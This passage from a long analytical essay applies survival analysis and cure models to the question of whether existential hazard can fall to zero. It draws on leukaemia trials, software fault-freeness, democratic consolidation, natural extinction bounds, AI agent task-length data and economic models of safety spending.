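In these models, as with fixed types in the mixture cure model, the predicted hazard falls because survivors learn which hazard they probably face, even though no world becomes safer. If 1,000 worlds start at each rate in the Stern and Ng example, about 368 at Stern's rate and 905 at Ng's are intact after 1,000 years, so a surviving world has a 71 per cent chance of facing Ng's rate. Its inhabitants should then expect a hazard of 0.036 per cent a year, down from 0.055 per cent at the start. After 10,000 years, the expected hazard is almost exactly 0.01 per cent a year.

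The blog post *The Lindy Effect* explains that, for a gamma prior on the hazard with shape a and rate b, survival to time t leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + t. In the running example, a = 1 and b = 5, so the expected hazard starts at 0.2 per century and falls to 0.07 after ten centuries of survival and to 0.01 after a hundred.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the Lindy effect arises naturally under a constant or even a rising hazard if people are uncertain how large the hazard is, although the effect seems to require a falling hazard. For example, let each world's hazard rise in proportion to its age t, as 2λt, with λ unknown. With a gamma prior on λ where a = 1 and b = 5, survival is 5/(5 + t²) and the expected hazard is 2t/(5 + t²). The expected hazard peaks at 0.45 per century shortly after the second century, then falls to 0.19 after ten centuries and 0.02 after a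 hundred, even though every surviving world's own hazard grows tenfold between ten and a hundred centuries.

Nye had in mind a different kind of learning, one that lowers the hazard itself. If a forecast falls only because observers have learned about the hazard, that is no reason to think the next thousand years will be safer than the last thousand actually were.

### Tarsney's long-run rate

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies the argument to the very long run. He asks how long the benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe would last, and defines r as the yearly rate, starting a thousand years from now, of events that would cancel that benefit. These events include later catastrophes and the rise of another civilization that would have replaced ours if ours had been lost. So r is somewhat broader than the hazard, and it can be high even if the future is not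 dangerous.

Tarsney considers r the most consequential number in his model and the hardest to estimate. He is fairly confident that it is below one in a hundred per year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values as small as 10^−20, which would be negligible over the 100 trillion years until the last stars burn out. Estimating r is difficult partly because published estimates of how often civilizations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

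In his main model, people eventually settle other star systems. He compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, and deliberately chooses assumptions that favour the health spending. Reducing existential risk does more expected good if r is below about 0.000135 a year. It does about 0.0003 times as much expected good as the health programme when r is 0.001, about three times as much when r is 0.0001, and about 47 million times as much when r is 0.000001. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in r makes reducing existential risk about ten thousand times as valuable, because a longer-lived civilization also reaches more stars.

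Given such differences, Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to settle on a single best guess for r. He instead proposes a probability of at least one in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, at least one in a thousand that r is no higher than one in a million. The combined minimum is only one in a million, but it is enough to make the expected value 47 times that of the health programme, even if r is otherwise 0.001. He adds in a footnote that uncertainty about a constant r makes the rate effectively fall with time, because a long period without such an event is evidence for lower values.

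Tarsney does not choose a full distribution for r, because the answer would depend heavily on its tails. Two simple priors illustrate this, taking r to include only catastrophes. The first spreads probability evenly over rates between 0 and 10^−2 per year. The second spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude between 10^−20 and 10^−2 per year, so a rate between 10^−9 and 10^−8 is as likely as one between 10^−3 and 10^−2.

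| Years | Survival, even over rates | Survival, even over orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 93% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 76% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 60% |
| 100 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 32% |

A prior that is uniform over hazard rates and one that is uniform over their orders of magnitude could both pass for modest statements of ignorance. The first gives a hazard below one in a billion a probability of only one in ten million, while the second gives it 61 per cent. Neither has a point mass at zero hazard, so both give a surviving fraction of zero in the limit. But the second gives a substantial chance of outlasting the stars, and its survival curve falls close to zero only after about 10^20 years.

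### Jeffreys's point mass

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, distinguished a zero rate of exceptions from a near-zero rate in his work on scientific laws. Under Laplace's uniform prior, no number of confirming cases can make it probable that a law has no exceptions, because ever rarer exceptions remain possible. Jeffreys therefore gave a law without exceptions a positive prior probability.

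For a civilization, the uniform prior makes every risk of catastrophe per period, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The chance of surviving n periods is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). For a world that has already survived n periods, the chance of surviving m more is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 periods of survival, the chance of surviving the next one is 99.9 per cent, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and another million about 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is zero, however long the record of survival.

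Now give a risk of exactly zero the probability q and spread the rest evenly as before. With q in place of π and 1/(n + 1) in place of S_u(t), the earlier formula for a surviving world's chance of being secure becomes

q(n + 1)/(1 + qn).

When q is small, this probability reaches one half after about 1/q periods. If q is 1 per cent, surviving 100 periods raises the probability to 50 per cent, and surviving 1,000 raises it to 91 per cent. If q is one in a million, surviving 1,000 periods raises it to only 0.1 per cent.

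The formula is fragile because its result depends on the length of the period to which the uniform prior applies. With q at 1 per cent, a hundred years of survival raise the probability of being secure to 50 per cent if the prior applies to the risk per year, but only to 2 per cent if it applies to the risk per century. A uniform prior on yearly risk implies that half of all susceptible worlds fail in their first year, so surviving a century is strong evidence of security under that prior.

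### Software that may be free of faults

Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar problem, since they need to predict that it will work for much longer than anyone can test it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That may mean 100 million to a billion flights, but flight tests before certification provide perhaps a thousand.

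Their solution is a probability p that the software contains no dangerous faults. If it does contain some, let it fail on any given flight with probability f. The chance of n flights without failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n,

which is the mixture cure model under another name. The first term doesn't depend on n, so 99 per cent confidence that the software is free of faults gives at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however many flights there are.

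Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give a smaller example. To be 90 per cent sure that a system will handle 10,000 separate demands without an accident, engineers would have to show that its chance of failure per demand is no more than about one in 100,000. A 90 per cent probability that the system has no faults gives at least the same assurance. They add that regulators and the public would still want some limit on the risk in case the software has faults, which testing can help to provide.

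A prior for the failure rate of faulty software is hard to choose. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, and that software experts get very little. So they fix only p, the prior probability that the software has no faults, and look for the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction. They prove that this prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. A few successful tests practically rule out a rate close to 1, and a rate close to zero makes failure unlikely in the period ahead, so the worst rate lies between them. When the forecast period is about as long as the past record, the worst rate is one at which we would expect slightly less than one failure in that period.

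If a world has a 50 per cent prior probability of being secure, their formula gives it at least an 83 per cent chance of lasting as long again as it already has. This minimum falls to 60 per cent for ten times as long, 52 per cent for a hundred times as long, and 50 per cent for ever. A long record is therefore good evidence against hazards that would have struck by now, but almost no evidence against those that act much more slowly. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to optimistic conclusions, as the uniform prior on yearly risk did, because assuming a failure rate closer to 1 makes each success stronger evidence of perfection.

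These formulas treat each demand as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and notes that all the test inputs may have been easy ones, so even an infeasible amount of testing might not establish that the software is reliable. But if the software could be free of faults, the assessor's confidence can still grow with every success. A civilization may likewise have had a run of easy centuries, but if it could be free of existential hazard, its inhabitants' confidence could still grow with each century it survives.

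The comparison with software is limited because a civilization keeps changing its own environment, for example by inventing new weapons. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and it concerns systems simple enough for this to be possible. For a civilization, a point mass at zero hazard gives probability to being safe even from dangers nobody has thought of yet. This is a far stronger claim than that software works correctly on a known range of inputs.

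### How many civilizations last

It is also possible to be uncertain about the surviving fraction itself. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, put a prior on the share f of civilizations that become long-lived, meaning that they survive their early dangers and may go on to colonize a galaxy. A long-lived civilization contains R times as many people as a short-lived one, where R may be a million or a billion. (It is large but finite, so its members need not survive for ever.)

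Their evidence is that people on Earth live in a civilization that is not yet long-lived. If most civilizations were long-lived, almost everybody would be born into the later stages of a very large one, and such an early position would be rare. For a randomly chosen person in the universe, its probability is

1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

Living early is therefore evidence for a small f. This *universal doomsday argument* is milder than the traditional doomsday argument, which is about our civilization alone. If we start with an even chance of becoming long-lived, the traditional argument lowers it to about 1/R, or one in a million if R is a million. If there are many civilizations and every value of f is equally likely at first, the probability is about 1/log R, or 7 per cent for the same R. The traditional result follows from Gerig and colleagues' model if all civilizations share the same fate, so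 that f is either 0 or 1.

The chance of becoming long-lived is much lower if there are several independent threats. With N threats and a uniform prior on the share of civilizations that survive each one, the chance is roughly N!/(log R)^N when log R is much larger than N. The table gives this chance for R = 1 million, before and after accounting for people's early position.

| Threats | Before | After |
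|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

The number of threats is unknown, since nobody before the 1930s could have imagined nuclear war. Gerig and colleagues try two priors for it, assuming that half of all civilizations survive each threat. Both priors can have an average of about three threats and give roughly a 40 per cent chance of survival before the update. (The paper puts both chances near 80 per cent, but its formulas give about half that.) If large numbers of threats become unlikely very quickly, as in a bell curve, the chance of survival after the update is about 2 per cent. If they become unlikely only exponentially, with each number of threats three quarters as probable as the number before it, the chance is about 4 in a million when R is a billion.

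After the update, the chance of becoming long-lived is about the harmonic mean of f (one divided by the average of 1/f), as long as f stays well above 1/R. A small probability of a very small f can therefore dominate the result. Gerig and colleagues give the example of a one in a million prior probability that only about a billionth of civilizations become long-lived, which alone limits our chance to one in a thousand. In contrast, the safest possibilities dominate when people average survival over an unknown hazard.

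The whole update depends on the assumption that people should regard themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who actually exists. If they should instead regard themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who might exist, as the self-indication assumption holds, their early position leaves the prior probability unchanged. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree with one another about which view is right.

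## Whether evidence can reveal the surviving fraction

If observations could settle how large the surviving fraction is, the choice of prior would matter much less. Doctors follow hundreds of patients and see many of them relapse, which is far better evidence than anyone can have about civilizations, but they often cannot tell a treatment that cures some patients from one that only delays relapse.

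### A plateau in a leukaemia trial

Medical statisticians usually draw a survival curve with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, introduced in 1958. The curve starts at 100 per cent. Whenever a patient fails, it loses a fraction of its current height equal to the fraction of patients under observation who failed, so one failure among 50 patients lowers it by 2 per cent of that height. Patients who leave the study, or reach its end without failing, count as under observation until their last day in it.

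*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) works through a trial of 261 adults with acute myeloid leukaemia. Failure meant death, relapse, or no remission after the first courses of treatment. Of the 261 patients, 174 failed, the last after 4.6 years. The longest follow-up was 7.3 years, so the event-free survival curve is level at 33 per cent for the final 2.7 years.

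The plateau suggests that a third of the patients were cured, but the curve is compatible with any cured share from 0 to 33 per cent. A model with any share π in that range reproduces the observed curve exactly if S_u(t) equals (S(t) − π)/(1 − π) up to 7.3 years and then falls to zero in any way. If π is 20 per cent, another 13 per cent of the patients will fail later, and if π is zero, all the remaining patients will. Choosing between these shares therefore requires an assumption about failures after the trial.

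A slow-failing group is hard to rule out even with many patients. Suppose the 87 patients who did not fail were all uncured, and each faced a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year after the last recorded failure. If doctors had watched all 87 for the whole 2.7 years, they would still have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

A survival curve can also end above zero by chance when nobody is cured, because the patient with the longest follow-up may have left the study before failing. Maller and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each patient is equally likely to leave first or fail first. The curve then ends above zero in half of all samples, though only slightly in large ones. With 261 patients, a typical height would be about 6 per cent. Maller and Zhou developed two tests in the 1990s, the first of which compares the plateau's height with what chance would produce if nobody were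 cured. By this test, the plateau in the leukaemia trial is much higher than chance would be likely to produce.

### What counts as sufficient follow-up

The second test is whether follow-up is sufficient, which Maller and Zhou define as extending past the latest time at which any susceptible patient could fail. The height of the plateau converges to the true cured share as the number of patients grows if and only if this condition holds.

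The test uses the gap between the last failure and the end of the longest follow-up. If patients were still failing regularly when the study ended, the last failure in a large sample should come close to the end, so a long gap suggests that follow-up was long enough. To judge whether the gap is long enough, the statistician counts the failures in a period of the same length just before the last failure. If follow-up is too short and patients' observation periods end at evenly spread times, the chance of finding m or more failures in that period is about (3/4)^m. In the leukaemia trial, the gap is 980 days and the preceding 980 days contain 19 failures. The chance of finding that many if follow-up were too short is below 1 per cent, so the test rejects that hypothesis.

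This is good evidence that patients were no longer failing at the earlier rate. It is much weaker evidence against a low rate, such as the 0.1 per cent a year above, because a low rate would usually produce a gap of 2.7 years. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that the tests also don't determine how much longer doctors should watch patients when follow-up is too short.

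Taken literally, the condition is also impossible to meet in many common models. If susceptible patients have a constant hazard, a few of them may fail after any given date, so no study is long enough. Selukar and Othus therefore proposed a practical criterion called RECeUS, which requires that a cure model fit better than models without a cure, that the estimated cured share exceed 2.5 per cent, and that S_u divided by S be below 5 per cent at the end of follow-up. In the leukaemia trial, the fitted cured share is 32 per cent and the ratio is 0.6 per cent.

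In the running example, where half of all worlds are secure and the rest face a constant hazard, the ratio drops below 5 per cent after about nine centuries. If the hazard of the susceptible worlds instead falls as c/(1 + t), the drop takes more than 500 centuries. Applying the criterion also requires observing enough worlds to estimate the curves.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend that statisticians first ask doctors whether a cure is plausible, then check by eye whether the curve levels off and failures become rarer towards the end, and only then apply such criteria. For this kind of leukaemia, doctors typically regard patients who survive five years as cured, although late relapses are possible. Without that judgment, which comes from outside the trial, the case for a cure would be much weaker.

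They also accept that "cured" often means only that the hazard has become negligible. Treating a negligible hazard as zero causes little error over a human lifetime, but it could cause a large one over the millions of years that a civilization might last.

### When a formula identifies the cured share

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same results. Amico and Van Keilegom distinguish two meanings of the word, which give very different impressions of what data can establish.

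In the weaker sense, a mixture cure model is identifiable if no two combinations of π and S_u give the same survival curve over all time. Hanin and Huang worked out in 2014 when this holds, correcting mistakes in earlier proofs. It holds, for example, if the failure times of the uncured follow a Weibull, gamma, lognormal or log-logistic distribution. But this result assumes that we know the entire curve, including the part after the study ends.

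In the stronger sense, one setting must fit the data a study can collect better than all others, even though observation stops. The proofs of this require sufficient follow-up. Maller and colleagues describe related work by Li, Taylor and Sy from 2001. If the statistician specifies the form of S_u, the model is identifiable whether or not a formula also describes how the probability of cure depends on a patient's characteristics. When follow-up is short, however, a wide range of settings fits the data almost equally well, so the estimates are very imprecise and it is hard to tell whether any patients were cured.

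A formula for S_u helps to estimate π because its parameters can be fitted to early failures and then used to predict late ones. The estimate is therefore reliable only if late failures follow the same formula as early ones. In the leukaemia trial, cure models with Weibull, gamma and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, yet such models can imply different cured shares. A log-logistic curve tends to give a smaller cured share because it has a long tail of late failures.

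All three cure models fit much better than any of the four models without a cure that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues tried. This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the four did not include a curve that followed the best cure model for 7.3 years and then fell to zero. Such a curve would have fitted just as well.

### How forecasts from cure models have fared

In simulations, cure models can substantially overestimate survival when there is no cure or when follow-up is very short. Othus and colleagues checked this on six leukaemia trials by fitting cure models to the early data, then refitting them with three to ten more years of follow-up. In four of the trials, the early estimate of long-term survival was higher than the later one. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that the direction of the error was not predictable in general, so lowering all early estimates would not reliably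 correct them.

Regulators have been cautious about cure models. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, receives survival forecasts from drug companies. A 2020 review of 26 of its cancer immunotherapy appraisals found that eight included a cure model, and that such a model was considered suitable for the decision in only three.

Cure models fitted to one year of data on a cell therapy for lymphoma accurately predicted survival at four years, while standard models did not. This supports the early part of the predicted curve, but it doesn't establish that the survivors will never relapse, because a cure and a long delay before relapse look the same over that period.

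Poor records can mislead as much as short ones. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found little sign of a cured share in one group of 48 transplant patients followed for up to 1.6 years. When they discarded the data after the first year, the evidence favoured one. The trial had actively monitored patients for only one year, so the researchers suspect that uneven reporting after that distorted the longer record.

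### Democracies that may be past the danger of collapse

Political scientists have applied the same model to societies, which resemble civilizations more than patients do. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik, 2008) treats a democracy as either consolidated, meaning it will not return to authoritarian rule, or still at risk. Nobody can observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, because one still at risk may survive when circumstances happen to favour it. The model estimates the chance that a democracy consolidates and the timing of collapse in democracies that do not.

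A country's level of economic development, type of executive and authoritarian past affected whether its democracy consolidated, but had no effect on when unconsolidated democracies failed. Only economic recessions affected the timing. Svolik concluded that many existing democracies were consolidated, and that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early collapse and overestimated the risk of late collapse.

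An invented example shows how such errors arise. Of 100 democracies, 50 are consolidated and face no risk, while the other 50 each face a yearly risk of 5 per cent. The average risk is 2.5 per cent in the first year and about 0.6 per cent after forty years, when few of the vulnerable ones are left. A researcher who assumed that all 100 faced the same constant risk would estimate it at 1.5 per cent, too low at the start and too high at the end.

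Svolik's later work complicates the optimistic conclusion. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik separates military coups from takeovers by elected leaders and looks for a large, lasting drop in the risk of each as a democracy ages. Svolik finds that new democracies do consolidate against coups, but not against takeovers by incumbents. A democracy that has outlived the danger of coups could therefore look secure while the risk of a takeover by its own government remains as high as before. In *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), Svolik asks when ordinary people will check the authoritarian ambitions of elected politicians, and considers the answer central to understanding the most prominent change in how democracies survive since the Cold War.

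One later collapse would not refute the 2008 model. If it gave each of 50 democracies a 95 per cent chance of being consolidated, two or three should be vulnerable. A proper test would compare each country's estimated probability with what happened afterwards, and count takeovers separately from coups. Such a test is at least possible for democracies, because many exist and some have failed.

### One world and no failures

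Humanity is a single case, and it has not failed. Its survival to time t favours the hypothesis that it is secure over the hypothesis that it is susceptible by a ratio of 1/S_u(t), the factor in the earlier updating formula. Survival alone provides no further evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If a susceptible world faces a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year from them, S_u(81) is exp(−0.81), or 44 per cent, and the ratio is about 2.2. Someone who began with a 10 per cent probability of being secure from that danger should now hold 20 per cent. (Rendall's estimate of roughly 1 per cent is for nuclear war, which people might survive, so the existential hazard is presumably lower and the evidence weaker.)

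| Yearly hazard of a susceptible world | Evidence for security after 81 years | Years until the evidence reaches 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,300 to 1 | 30 |
| 1% | 2.2 to 1 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1.08 to 1 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.008 to 1 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0001 to 1 | 3 million |

So 81 years of survival are strong evidence against a hazard of 10 per cent and practically no evidence against one in a million.

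The smallest hazards also limit how strongly the whole survival record can support security. Suppose that, conditional on being susceptible, a person assigns a probability of one tenth to hazards of around one in a billion a year. S_u then cannot fall much below one tenth for millions of years, because nearly all worlds with such hazards remain intact. Survival over that time can therefore favour security by at most about 10 to 1, even if it rules out every larger hazard. The point mass that Jeffreys gave to a law without exceptions must come from a source other than the survival record.

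### The bound on natural extinction

For natural dangers, the record is much longer than 81 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time that humans have lasted to estimate how high the yearly rate of extinction from all natural causes could be. This method covers undiscovered dangers, which might be left out if the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known dangers were simply added up.

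*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a constant yearly extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 would have a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000 its chance would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider the true rate likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 bound tightens to 1 in 870,000. They find these results consistent with the extinction rates of mammals, the typical lifespans of other hominin species and the frequency of mass extinctions.

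The result is only an upper bound. Two million years of survival cannot distinguish a natural hazard of one in a billion a year from zero.

The bound also does not cover new technologies, because it applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined since our ancestors faced them. The same method, applied to the 81 years since 1945, bounds the yearly hazard from nuclear weapons at 2.8 per cent, which is about 25,000 times weaker than the bound of 1 in 870,000. It gives no bound for technologies that do not exist yet. Some dangers are partly natural and partly technological, such as a new disease that arises naturally but may spread further because of modern travel.

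People must therefore judge the new dangers without a comparable record. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been historically very improbable or have never happened, so any estimate is deeply uncertain.

### Why observers always find a record of survival

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, so one might conclude that this survival is no evidence about the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this objection weakens their bound.

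In their models, a species can study its own survival only after reaching what they call observerhood, for instance by developing the science needed to date its own fossils. Suppose that extinction typically comes after a thousand years and observerhood after a million. A few species will still become observers before going extinct, but they will do so after only about a thousand years on average, so they will find a short record. A record of 200,000 years therefore remains strong evidence against such a high rate of extinction.

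If observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, selection can weaken the evidence only to a limited extent. Without selection, the likelihood of an extinction rate μ is exp(−μt). In the worst case, where observerhood is extremely slow to arrive, it becomes

(1 + μt) × exp(−μt).

The exponential still dominates when μt is large. The strictest version of the bound moves only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the looser version from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The bias is larger if the chance of observerhood rises over time or if several steps must occur in sequence.

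The bound fails completely only if becoming observers takes a fixed time close to the length of the record. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every observer finds a record at least that long whatever the extinction rate was, so a record of exactly that length carries no information about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because almost all biological and cultural processes involve some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. It would be strange if luck on that scale could never lead a species to become observers early.

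Their models apply less neatly to nuclear weapons. People in 1945 were already observers, so no waiting period biases the record since then. Someone alive in 1945 who has lived until today should therefore count the full ratio of 2.2. A person born later may object that their existence required the world to survive. If they treat their existence in 2026 as given, the record is certain under every hypothesis and the ratio falls to 1. If they regard themselves as chosen from everyone who might have existed, the ratio returns to 2.2, because more secure worlds than susceptible ones still contain people in 2026. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree about this, but it matters little here because the ratio is small either way.

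### Three hazard structures and one set of forecasts

With so little direct evidence, researchers may turn to expert forecasts. In 2026 Sepulveda-Jimenez used them to estimate the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years, a question he called ill-posed. He compared three structures for the hazard. In the first, a time of perils, the risk is high now and later becomes very low. In the second, civilization moves at random between several conditions, with competing risks of collapse. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

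He could tie only the natural extinction rate to evidence, using the bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. He assigned priors to the other rates and updated them on forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters exchanged arguments. The median estimate of the thousand-year risk ranged from about 1 to about 49 per cent across structures, and the differences between structures were larger than the uncertainty within any one of them.

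A forecast for 2100 mainly constrains the early part of the survival curve. In the running example, curves that agreed on the first century differed greatly after ten centuries. Sepulveda-Jimenez also had to account for extinction and unrecoverable collapse being different events, so he added a parameter for the relation between them. The forecasts barely moved his estimate of that parameter from its prior.

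He concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure. The range from 1 to 49 per cent may somewhat overstate the effect of structure. The low figure belongs to a case that he labels "post-alignment", which seems to assume that people have already solved a major part of the problem. If so, the cases differ in what has happened as well as in the shape of the hazard. But even the forecasts are opinions, and the forecasters, like him, had no failed civilizations to study.

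### The same ambiguity in AI agents

Researchers can repeat the experiment with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's chance of completing a task depends on how long the task takes a person. The chance falls as tasks get longer, so the results look like a survival curve in which an unrecoverable mistake takes the place of death.

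Ord noted in 2025 that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. Later Weibull fits gave a shape constant k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced models, and in 2026 he concluded that an agent's hazard probably falls as it works through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Tasks differ in difficulty, and agents fail early on the hard ones, just as susceptible worlds fail early and the secure ones remain. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to all the tasks together gave k = 0.53.

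Zhao considers a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8), where h is the length at which agents succeed half the time. With a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, a falling, constant or even rising hazard within each task can produce exactly this curve. Testing more tasks would not distinguish these explanations, because all three imply the same chance of success on any single attempt.

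Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks from that of a hazard that changes during a task. If outcomes vary mainly because some tasks are harder than others, two attempts at the same task will usually end the same way. At length h, the probability that both succeed is 33 per cent if the hazard falls with k = 0.8, 36 per cent if it is constant, and 43 per cent if it rises with k = 2. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task all end the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent. A separate analysis of those data used the repeated attempts to correct for differences in difficulty and found values of k above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises.

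A second run of civilization would distinguish fixed types from steady improvement in the same way. In the running example, both give a world a 50 per cent chance of never failing. If each world could start again, both its runs would last for ever in 50 per cent of cases under fixed types, because the same worlds would be safe again, but in only 25 per cent under steady improvement. Nobody can run a civilization twice, so this evidence is available only for AI agents.

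Repeated trials are not enough even for AI agents, because treating task length as time assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps in all four, and much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the instructions. Success rates for whole tasks could not have shown this, because they don't score the same opening steps at two different lengths.

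## What could bring the hazard near zero and keep it there

Humanity's record of survival is weak evidence about small hazards, so anyone who expects the hazard to approach zero has to name a cause that would lower it and keep it low. Most proposed causes support the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level. Sagan used the phrase in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) for the period when a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit its use.

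In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space would lower existential risk far enough. He points out that people who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful. By that reasoning, the risk should rise unless people soon learn to manage it.

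### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why people might reduce the hazard. Poor societies gain a lot from extra consumption, so they accept dangerous technologies. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

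In their model, the level of technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard is

h = h₀ × A^α × x^β,

where h₀ and α are positive, and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But if people keep their consumption fixed and devote all further growth to safety, x falls as 1/A and the hazard falls as 1/A^(β−α). If β were no larger than α, they could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero.

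How much the planner gives up depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The utility of consuming C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C if γ is 1. The larger γ is, the less a rich person gains from consuming more, and if γ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1). Under the best policy, the surviving fraction is positive if and only if γ is above 1.

A 1 per cent rise in consumption, C, adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). A 1 per cent rise in the hazard, h, does damage in proportion to hV, where V is the value the planner puts on the whole future. The planner keeps the gain and the damage in a fixed ratio, so the hazard is proportional to C^(1−γ)/V. Consumption grows exponentially in the long run. If γ is above 1, V levels off and the hazard falls exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, V grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls as 1/t, too slowly to leave any chance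 of surviving for ever. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ) and the hazard settles at a positive constant.

To illustrate the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology grows by 2 per cent a year, that the present hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year, and that γ is 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in macroeconomics. The hazard rises for another 25 years or so, to just under 0.18 per cent a year, and then falls, eventually at a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. About 65 per cent of worlds never fail. The chance of surviving the next century is about 86 per cent, close to the 5 in 6 in the running example.

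The planner can be short-sighted, because the condition on γ is the same for any discount rate. This simulation discounts future benefits by 2 per cent a year. But the sacrifices are large. A century after the peak, people would consume only about 30 per cent of what they could, and that share would keep shrinking by about 1.2 per cent a year for ever. They would still get richer, because technology would grow faster than the share shrank.

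### Growth that stops, or that outruns safety

If technology stopped improving, the hazard would stop falling and every world would eventually fail. Even continued growth may not prevent this if it is too slow. With the simulation's parameters, if technology grew only as t^k, the hazard would fall as 1/t^(k/5), so k would have to be above 5 for any world to last.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress usually improves the chance of never failing, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap raises the surviving fraction by about 0.7 percentage points. Their conclusion holds when the danger comes from having a technology, but when it comes from developing one, faster progress can raise or lower that chance. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, and safety policy does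 not respond, faster development only makes the same total risk arrive sooner.

They also show that acceleration can bring the surviving fraction to zero, using an example in which safety does not keep up. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total over all time is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With k = 0.5, the total is 2 and about 14 per cent of worlds never fail. If people speed up technology so that k = 1.5, every world fails. The hazard keeps falling in both cases, so people in the faster world would see the danger shrink every year and might think they were on the way to security.

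### Whether people would buy enough of it

Thorstad thinks the economic argument is probably the best one for a time of perils. He criticized an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption caused the danger. He objected that people who worry about existential risk mostly blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since added technology to the hazard function and believe the new model withstands this criticism.

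His other objections still apply. Safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing it now would be a bad idea. Real governments also don't behave like the model's planner, because each country suffers only part of the loss from a global catastrophe and would rather leave the cost of prevention to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result requires good policy, at least eventually, and that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn it.

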